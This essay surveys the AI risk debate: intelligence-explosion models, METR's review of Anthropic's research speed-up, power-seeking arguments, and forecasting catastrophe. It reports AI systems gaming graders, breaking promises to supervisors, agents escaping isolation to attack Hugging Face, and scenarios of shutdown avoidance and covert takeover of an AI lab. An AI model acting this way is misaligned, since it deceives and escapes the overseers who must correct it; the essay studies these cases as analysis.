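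The model therefore predicts that progress will accelerate if λ/β is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. Over a few years, the two cases differ less than this suggests. Even at a ratio of 1.2, the fifth doubling is only about a quarter quicker than the first. A sudden explosion would need a much higher ratio, or a large jump in research effort when AI takes over the work. Such a jump could also happen with a ratio below 1, and would produce a burst of rapid progress that later slowed.

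### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers estimate λ/β from historical data. If research effort grows at a steady rate, *A* should eventually grow λ/β times as fast as *S*, so dividing *A*'s growth rate by *S*'s gives the ratio. Both rates are hard to measure. Epoch AI's estimates for different kinds of software, such as chess programs and image recognition, fall on both sides of 1.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the ratio, with a median of 1.2. If the ratio's logarithm is uniformly distributed over that range, the ratio has about a 58% chance of exceeding 1. They also accounted for the size of the initial jump and for how close software already is to the limits of efficiency. They estimated a chance of about 60% that an explosion would produce more than three years of progress in one year.

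*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the EA Forum, uses growth figures from an AI lab. Research computing power grows at a rate of 1.3, staff at 0.85, and software efficiency at 1.1, which means efficiency triples every year. The post gives computing power two-thirds of the weight in research effort and staff one-third, so effort grows at about 1.15. The ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth is then roughly 0.96, just below the 1 needed for an explosion. But if AI multiplies only the staff, two-thirds of the effort stays as it was, and the effective ratio falls to about 0.3. On these figures, an explosion is narrowly out of reach if the supply of chips grows along with the AI workforce, and very far out of reach if it doesn't.

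### Diminishing returns and physical limits

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes the most thorough case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). One of his reasons is that ideas get harder to find. The density of transistors on computer chips doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s sustaining that pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

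This is good evidence that β is above zero, but it doesn't show that β is larger than λ. Research effort grew 18-fold in about 43 years, or roughly 7% a year, while chip density grew about 35% a year, which gives a ratio of around 5. The ratio for brainpower alone must be lower, because chip researchers also had increasingly expensive equipment, and the ratio for software may differ. Still, automated research can lead to explosive progress in a field even if ideas there get much harder to find.

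Thorstad also points to bottlenecks: the parts of research that AI can't speed up will eventually limit how fast the whole process goes. People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that AI will take over those parts too. This reply is reasonable when the slow part is writing or planning, but weak when it is waiting for a chip factory to be built.

Thorstad's last major objection concerns physical limits, and he is right that nothing can improve forever. Chip designers are already working with features only a few dozen atoms wide. But the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows intelligence at least as efficient as ours, and nobody has shown that the limit is close to the brain's efficiency. Thorstad is disputing the claim that long, accelerating growth will make machines vastly more intelligent than people, and Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking assumes much less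 than that.

Chollet made a related case in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence always suits a particular environment, and that most human ability comes from civilization (books, tools and other people) rather than from individual brains. He pointed out that none of the billions of humans who have lived has designed a mind greater than their own. Science does improve itself, since its discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, but by Chollet's account it has made only linear progress while its resources grew exponentially.

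Yudkowsky replied the same year that human brains evolved for hunting and gathering but also took people to the moon, so one kind of mind can cope with environments very unlike the one that shaped it. Chollet's claim about civilization also does little to rule out an intelligence explosion among AI agents, which can already work together in large numbers and use the books and tools people have made.

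His point about science is better, but it depends on the scale, since a straight line on one scale can be an exponential curve on another. Scores on combined AI benchmarks have risen in roughly straight lines while effective compute multiplied many times over, and few people would call that progress slow. His point does work as a warning about the model, because a thousandfold increase in *A* doesn't necessarily make AI a thousand times better at anything people care about.

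### Experiments need computing power

Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize with Barnett, and his colleagues have argued for a more specific bottleneck, computing power. AI researchers find out whether an idea works by training models, which takes chips. A company that can afford 100 test runs a week would still have only 100 if it had ten times as many researchers. Clever researchers can choose better tests and make each one smaller, but Erdil thinks they can't replace most of the computing power.

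How much limited computing power would slow AI research depends on how well labour can substitute for it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to estimate this from data on four leading AI companies. In its simpler analysis, the two can largely replace each other, but in a second, which accounts for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments on the largest models, they can't. If the first analysis is right, a huge AI workforce could keep progress accelerating on the chips a company already has, whereas under the second, extra workers would soon add little without more chips.

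Many modellers assume something in between, where adding more of either input always helps, but by less and less. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Ten times the labour on the same chips then gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times the progress. This formula also makes an explosion harder to reach, because λ/β has to exceed 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, instead of 1.

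### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models for the work.

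The main measurement in the public version is Anthropic's own variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains and make the 1.9 figure too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison misleading but would not affect the 1.9 figure.

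METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when it began, than they do now. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

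Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations" even to those who saw it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

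The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement. There are some reasons to do so. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. Its conclusions also weren't what people close to the subject had expected. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.)

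The private evidence also seems to have been slightly more alarming than Anthropic's public statements. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version of the same report the company put its central estimate just under two, and said that this was more likely too high than too low but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

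### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted parts. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more.

The argument is that AI progress comes from both training compute and better software, and that AI has sped up only the software. If overall progress has doubled in speed, software progress must have more than doubled, and Cotra estimates that it is 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Ho's best guess of a tenfold yearly efficiency gain leads to the same range, since with training compute growing fivefold a year, software would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast as before to double the overall growth rate.

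Next, software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that it would take roughly ten times the labour in total, equivalent to every researcher at Anthropic doing ten days' work each day.

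Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close, but this is weak support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the survey was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

Cotra then supposes that the acceleration compounds. Better models help researchers build still better models faster, so the pace doubles again much sooner than it did the first time. On this "naive extrapolation", as Cotra calls it, superintelligence arrives within a year.

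The assumptions behind the tenfold figure also imply that compounding would be hard. Under them, the first doubling of the pace took about seven times the original labour. If training compute kept growing as before, doubling the pace again would require software to improve about 6.1 times as fast as it originally did. That would take about 37 times the original labour, even if ideas got no harder to find. The next models would therefore need to make researchers about five times as productive as they are now. Cotra thinks models have already gone from little help to a tenfold speed-up, so a further fivefold gain isn't absurd, but it is far from automatic.

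### Reasons to doubt that it compounds

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have had a one-off increase in its rate of progress. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, and then kept improving at that rate. Nobody attributed that change to coding agents, which were still poor. Anthropic's models began to improve faster by a similar amount in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning explains both changes, Anthropic has only caught up with OpenAI, which adopted the method earlier.

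This fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, and METR's own view that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It doesn't explain why METR thinks AI is the main cause now, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for that judgement. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the public data also fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz and dprkay both think the scores of unreleased models rule out a jump alone. A jump with a smaller increase in the growth rate is still a much weaker basis for extrapolation than a doubling.

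Extra chips for experiments may also explain part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company's computing power for experiments is separate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more chips to test their ideas. Allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. In Greenblatt's formula, tripling software progress takes about 7.4 times the labour if only labour increases, but three times the labour if the company also triples its computing power for experiments.

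Tadepalli's estimate is based on Anthropic's incentives, not on published figures for its chips. But if it is right, it undermines a conclusion that many readers drew from METR's study. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that more labour has already roughly doubled the pace without running into a shortage of computing power, and that this rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument. That follows only if growth in experimental computing power did not also speed up. If it did, labour and computing power grew together, and the study provides little evidence about what happens when only labour grows.

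Davidson takes the study as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. A shortage of chips could still slow progress, and some new methods may work only on models larger than a company can yet train. He thinks it "could go either way". He adds that even without an explosion, full automation would make progress two to three times as fast, and that society isn't ready for that either.

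Despite his doubts, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. He was speaking with Kokotajlo, who gave more than 50%, in a conversation that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. They agreed that even a 20% chance calls for a serious plan. Descriptions of Erdil as a sceptic should include his 20% estimate, which is higher than most of the probabilities of catastrophe elsewhere in this dispute.

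### Measurements for 2027

The most direct test is whether Anthropic's pace keeps rising. If AI's speedup of AI research compounds, the company's index should be climbing at well over twice its old rate by the autumn of 2027, perhaps at three or four times. If nostalgebraist is right, it should still be climbing at about twice the old rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. The test needs harder benchmarks, because the latest models score near the maximum on many current ones.

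The pace of AI progress would be more informative if we also knew how much of the research AI does. Anthropic has proposed that companies publish this share, along with how they allocate their computing power and how well they oversee their agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Extrapolating from these figures, Todd expects Claude to lead the research by mid-2027 and possibly to do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If the share rises to 80% and models improve no faster than they do now, either something other than labour is holding progress back or ideas are getting harder to find about as fast as AI adds researchers. In both cases, Cotra's extrapolation would fail.

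The most important missing figure is how much computing power companies have for experiments. A company could report how fast this computing power grew before and after October 2025 without revealing any research secrets, which would largely settle Tadepalli's objection. The EA Forum post on experiments also proposes randomly assigning computing budgets within a lab. Some teams could receive more chips, others more AI agents, and others both. If the teams with only extra agents made nearly as much progress as the teams with both, Erdil's objection would be much weaker. If they made little more progress than before, the supply of chips would be the limit on research, and a government that wanted to slow an intelligence explosion would know to restrict chips.

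## Whether capable AI would seek power or escape control

An intelligence explosion could still end well if the systems it produced reliably did what people wanted. Many effective altruists doubt that they would, because they think even machines whose goals differ widely would have the same reasons to gain power and resist correction. Philosophers have criticized the logic of this argument, and LeCun and Pinker think it attributes human instincts to machines. Some evidence emerged in 2026, when researchers measured how far training makes a model side with its grader against its developers, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an evaluation.

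### Different goals, similar means

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) is the standard statement of the argument's two main claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so the thesis implies that a brilliant machine could have counting grains of sand as its only final goal, though not that anyone is likely to build one.

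The other claim, instrumental convergence, is that some things would help with almost any final goal. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping that goal, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He was building on the work of Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist who wrote in 2008 about the "basic drives" of AI.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the best-known example. Suppose somebody tells a robot to fetch coffee. Nobody has given the robot a wish to survive, but it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep people away from the switch. The example works only if fetching coffee is the robot's only goal. If it gave enough weight to its owner's wishes, it would let the owner switch it off. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they would treat a person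 reaching for the switch as evidence that they should stop.

Bostrom argues that a modest goal doesn't remove the problem. A machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could make them and then use more and more resources to check the count. Each check adds almost no certainty, but it is still worth doing if it has no downside for the machine. This conclusion also assumes that the machine has no better use for the resources.

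### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace such examples with proofs. They considered an agent in a world with a finite number of states, each with a reward. The agent's actions move it from one state to another. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that gets the agent as much reward as possible.

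They define the power of a state *s* as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and R(s) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, because it stays in one state, whose average reward is 1/2. If it can settle in either of two states, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With 99 states, its power would be 0.99.

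The main theorems compare actions across every way of shuffling a set of rewards among the states. Roughly, if one action leaves the agent with all the options that another would and some extra ones, it is the better choice in at least as many shuffles as the other. For example, suppose an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can end up permanently in any of 100 states, all with different rewards, and one of them is "off". "Off" is the best state in just 1% of the shuffles. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man, where most ways of assigning rewards make it better not to die immediately, even if the rewards are unrelated to the game's score.

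So a machine could avoid shutdown without any human-like instinct. But the proofs cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman policies are rarely optimal in complicated tasks, and that designers usually try to choose good rewards. They only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, extends the theory to policies that systems learn through training.

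### Thorstad on useful power and catastrophic power

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorems establish much less than the case for catastrophe requires. An agent could find power useful without pursuing it, or could pursue some power without wanting anything like enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

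Thorstad objects to counting shuffles. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most rewards favour going there. So either designers have an easy way to make dangerous machines harmless, or the number of available states is weak evidence of what a real agent will do. Thorstad suspects that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same. If so, the fact that "off" is only one state is also weak evidence of whether the agent will avoid it.

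The best reply is to concede the point about counting. Developers don't assign goals at random, so the theorems can't be used to estimate how likely a dangerous goal is. They do show that planning alone can give a machine a reason to avoid shutdown. Whether a real system acts on that reason depends on what else it learned to value in training.

The bank example is less convincing because most people have no realistic chance of great power, so their restraint is weak evidence of how an agent with such a chance would act. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney partly defends instrumental convergence and argues that it is more likely to predict agents' behavior when they have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. This reply applies only to future systems with such opportunities.

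Thorstad also doubts that training could go wrong badly enough to be dangerous. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. Many well-known failures involve very simple systems, such as an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad thinks a model that has learned from nearly all areas of human knowledge is much less likely to make that kind of mistake. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about a scenario of Russell's in which an AI gives everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It answered that it would not do this, and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer is good evidence that the model understood what people want, but weak evidence about how a model will behave when it has a task to finish, because a system can recognize that an action is wrong and still take it.

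### Gallow on random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow concedes more to Bostrom than Thorstad does but still finds little instrumental convergence. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out what she would probably do. When she chooses once between two actions, her desires are equally likely to favour either one. In more complicated decisions, she is biased toward actions that leave less to chance, keeping her present desires, and having more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. He also points out that although becoming a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, he is unlikely to try, because it would take too much time and might well fail.

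His mathematics is less comforting than this suggests, because he also proves that Sia has at least a 1 ÷ 2^(n−1) chance of choosing any particular one of *n* actions. If wiping out humanity were one of three actions open to her, she would choose it at least a quarter of the time. This is due to her random desires, not instrumental convergence. Since nobody plans to build a machine with random desires, we can't learn much about real systems from either the reassuring results or the alarming one.

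The bias toward keeping present desires is still a significant concession, because developers correct a model by retraining it, and an agent that wants to keep its desires has a reason to prevent that. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, because once an agent has dropped a goal, it is no longer failing to serve a goal it has. But before the change the agent does have the goal, and it can foresee the consequences of losing it. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic doubt. Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin doubts that the existing accounts support the conclusion that AI would be dangerous.

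### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in a 2022 paper that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that could take over the world would need general intelligence like that of people, including the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. But the orthogonality thesis assumes that intelligence is only skill at finding means to a given goal. Müller and Cannon conclude that the argument can't rely on both senses at once. A machine that can examine its goals could give up a foolish one, and a machine without that ability would not be capable enough to take over.

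Bostrom can answer that skill at planning is enough for both parts of the argument. A planner that deals with people has to understand their moral views to predict what they will do. It could therefore think about ethics extremely well without adopting any of it, just as a con artist can understand why fraud is wrong and still commit it. Some machines might change their goals after thinking about them, but this would make people safe only if it happened reliably and the new goals were acceptable to people.

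### LeCun and Pinker on instincts, guardrails and engineering

In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the desire to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. Our ancestors lived in groups and competed for status, so people tend to associate intelligence with ambition. Machines have no such ancestry, so LeCun and Zador saw no reason for them to want power unless somebody built in that desire.

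Bostrom had already answered a version of this argument. He disliked Omohundro's word "drives" because an agent can have a reason to do something without feeling an urge to do it. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill in a tax return, but people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims. A machine could likewise acquire resources because they serve its other aims. The difference between training and evolution may also be smaller than LeCun and Zador supposed. LLMs learn from text written by status-seeking humans, and reinforcement learning, like evolution, strengthens behavior that succeeds. If getting around obstacles raises a model's score, training will probably make the model more inclined to do it.

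LeCun proposes building fixed guardrails into a machine's objectives, so that its planner would search only for plans that satisfy them. A kitchen robot might look for the quickest way to serve dinner while obeying a rule against swinging a knife near people. This has an advantage over relying on an LLM to have learned good behavior, because the search rejects any plan that appears to break the rule. But somebody has to write the rule or train a network to recognize violations, and the rule or the network could contain mistakes. Suppose a network wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, and the system considers a million harmful plans. About 100 will get through, and if one of them scores better than every safe plan, the system will choose it. A system that searches more widely therefore needs a more accurate guardrail.

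Pinker expects engineers to handle such problems as they go. In *Enlightenment Now* he argued that they test machines before relying on them, and that balancing conflicting goals is part of being intelligent, so a machine that pursued one goal at any cost would not be very clever. In his letter to Alexander, he stands by his view that most catastrophe scenarios are "preposterous", including the one in which a machine turns human bodies into paperclips. Aviation is a good example of fixing problems as they arise, since investigators study each crash and later aircraft are safer. But this method works only if people survive the early failures and can recognize them. It would work badly on a machine that behaved well because it expected people to evaluate it.

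### Training for high scores

Christiano fears that developers are training models to behave this way. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit flaws in the grading, Forbes Australia reported.

A model that aims at a high score is hard to tell apart from one that aims to do what its developers intend, because the two behave identically whenever the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of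 each version and trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task while its leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The team then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
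|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version often acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning but still sided with the grader. This shows the weakness of Thorstad's test of GPT-4o, which measured only a model's statements about right and wrong. Højmark and colleagues also ran tests on harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the model on average sided with the grader more often as training progressed, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less. They also tested a version of an open OpenAI model that had already learned to cheat in training. It shifted toward the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

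These results concern coding tasks and unfinished models, so the o3 OpenAI released may have behaved differently. The documents also affected more than the model's beliefs about the grader. Both copies of the early version broke the promise much less often than the unaltered model, probably because so many documents about honesty made honesty more salient.

A model can also seek a high score without seeking power. The late version was honest 91% of the time when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so Pinker could reasonably conclude that developers should reward honesty. That will work where a grader can tell whether a model is honest, but not where the grader is easy to fool or nobody is checking. Højmark and colleagues add that a model might please its grader for a further reason, such as preventing changes to its goals, and that their test can't detect this. Such a model would have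 no reason to keep behaving well once people could no longer correct it.

Anthropic published more encouraging results in May 2026. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues trained an older Claude model to advise people about ethical dilemmas. Its misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test where it faced fictional dilemmas itself, even though that is quite different from giving advice. Training on documents that explained how Claude should act and why also helped, as did stories about AIs that behaved well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

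This supports Thorstad's view that broad training can produce good behaviour in unfamiliar situations. It also supports Christiano's worry about scores, because the most direct way of raising the test score improved behaviour the least elsewhere. But Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

### The July 2026 incident

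In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, about 1,200 agents began to communicate with one another, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of what agents did and how they reasoned. They had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, though METR says its report notes any removals that mattered to its conclusions.

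METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the test scored their work so that they could fool the scorer, not to steal answers. Errors in the test gave many agents impossible tasks, which they could pass only by cheating. METR describes agents joining the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assignment. Greenblatt's (2026) summary adds that agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. According to the LessWrong version of the report, one agent declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

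LeCun has "zero concerns" about such incidents. He says the agents were doing what people had asked, but their sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them) were "leaky and horribly designed" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, blames the people who warn of extinction. In his view, they imagine a superintelligence that can by definition defeat any security measure, so they neglect security and put all their hopes in alignment.

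Both explanations can be true. Poor containment explains how the agents were able to attack Hugging Face, and METR's account explains why they tried. LeCun is probably right that better sandboxes would have stopped them, and Korman is right that security matters even if some future machine could defeat it. But LeCun's claim that the agents did what people asked is true only of their goal, since nobody had asked them to attack another company to achieve it.

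The incident is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. The agents had a narrow goal, and they sought information, access and allies because these helped them pursue it. As far as anyone knows, they had no desire to dominate. In Thorstad's terms, they pursued some power, but not nearly enough to disempower humanity. Some ended their own runs early to gather information for the others, rather than trying to keep themselves running. This fits Bostrom's account, because he expected software agents to care more about preserving their goals than about preserving any one copy of themselves. Most of the activity came from a single unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, so the behaviour may depend heavily on how a model is trained.

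Cotra, one of the METR investigators, takes a much more alarming view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident felt to Cotra more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Cotra fears that later agents could establish a hidden presence inside an AI company, draw newer models into it and gradually gain control of the company's research. "Halfway" is hard to assess because the remaining steps differ in kind. The agents would need aims that lasted beyond a single test and would have to hide from people, which these agents mostly didn't try to do. But Cotra also saw agents help one another and build up the group's abilities without any benefit to their own tasks, which is harder to dismiss as an attempt to pass a test.

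### Evidence each side should count against itself

People who share Christiano's worry should become less concerned if developers tested released models with Højmark and colleagues' method and found that the models did what their developers wanted, whatever the models believed about the grader. The result would be stronger if it held as companies did more reinforcement learning. It should also be reassuring if agents given impossible tasks and an opportunity to cheat nearly always reported that they had failed.

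Thorstad and Pinker should become more concerned if models still sided with the grader after the best available safety training, or if incidents like July's continued after companies understood the cause and tried to fix it. LeCun's explanation would be hard to defend if agents broke out of sandboxes that independent security experts had judged sound. Researchers can test his guardrails sooner, by running a planner of his design in a simulation and having it search for loopholes in them. If agents gathered resources or resisted retraining when no score depended on it, LeCun and Zador could no longer say that machines seek power only if somebody builds in the desire.

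The hardest evidence to agree on is an AI's good behaviour. Someone who fears that an AI could be patient and deceptive can say it would behave well until it was strong enough to win. Critics fairly complain that no amount of good behaviour could then refute the fear. People with this fear should at least count good behaviour as evidence when a model had a real opportunity to gain by misbehaving and no sign that anyone was testing it.

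## What to do with an uncertain probability of catastrophe

Nobody can turn the evidence about how AI systems behave into a probability of catastrophe that both sides would accept, but governments, companies and donors still have to decide what to do. On that question, the two sides disagree more about how to reason and what to value than about the AI systems themselves.

### The objection to the numbers

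Pinker (2026) notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at one in five on one occasion and one in three on another. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins. In a 2023 passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, Pinker complained that each hypothetical step in these arguments multiplies our ignorance. That ignorance is a good reason to expect estimates to vary widely, but it doesn't show that the true figure is low.

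Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the case in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers, but there are no similar cases for extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid without having seen one hit, because they know how often small ones hit and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and they vary widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave at least a 12% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

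A good forecasting record doesn't help much in choosing between conflicting estimates of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is identical but never gives a probability below 1%. The second could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet by one common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better. That figure assumes the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%.

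Nobody can check forecasts of extinction against even 1,000 cases, but this may be possible for smaller disasters. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes a project involving Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, in which AI systems forecast how likely AI is to cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They give the largest loss less than a 0.5% chance by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. People can check the forecasts of small losses, which may help them judge the forecasts of large ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal doubts that this kind of evidence is enough to estimate existential risk, because AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and any trend would describe today's technology rather than the future technology people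 fear.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps heavily with EA. But that overlap can't fully explain the high estimates, since the superforecasters' median estimate was only about an eighth of the AI experts' median.

According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, a personal probability only has to be consistent with the person's other beliefs, so one reasonable person can say 1% and another 50%. The same is true of a general's judgement about an unprecedented war, and the general still has to act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object to governments restricting people's freedom because of figures that nobody can justify to the people affected. They want policies that would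 do some good even if the risk were negligible.

### Why inaction needs a number too

One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation. The reader thought that policies should also do some good if the risk turned out to be high.

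If, as Williams says, none of the sceptical arguments is decisive, the probability of catastrophe can't be zero. But it could still be 0.001% or 30%, and the difference matters a great deal.

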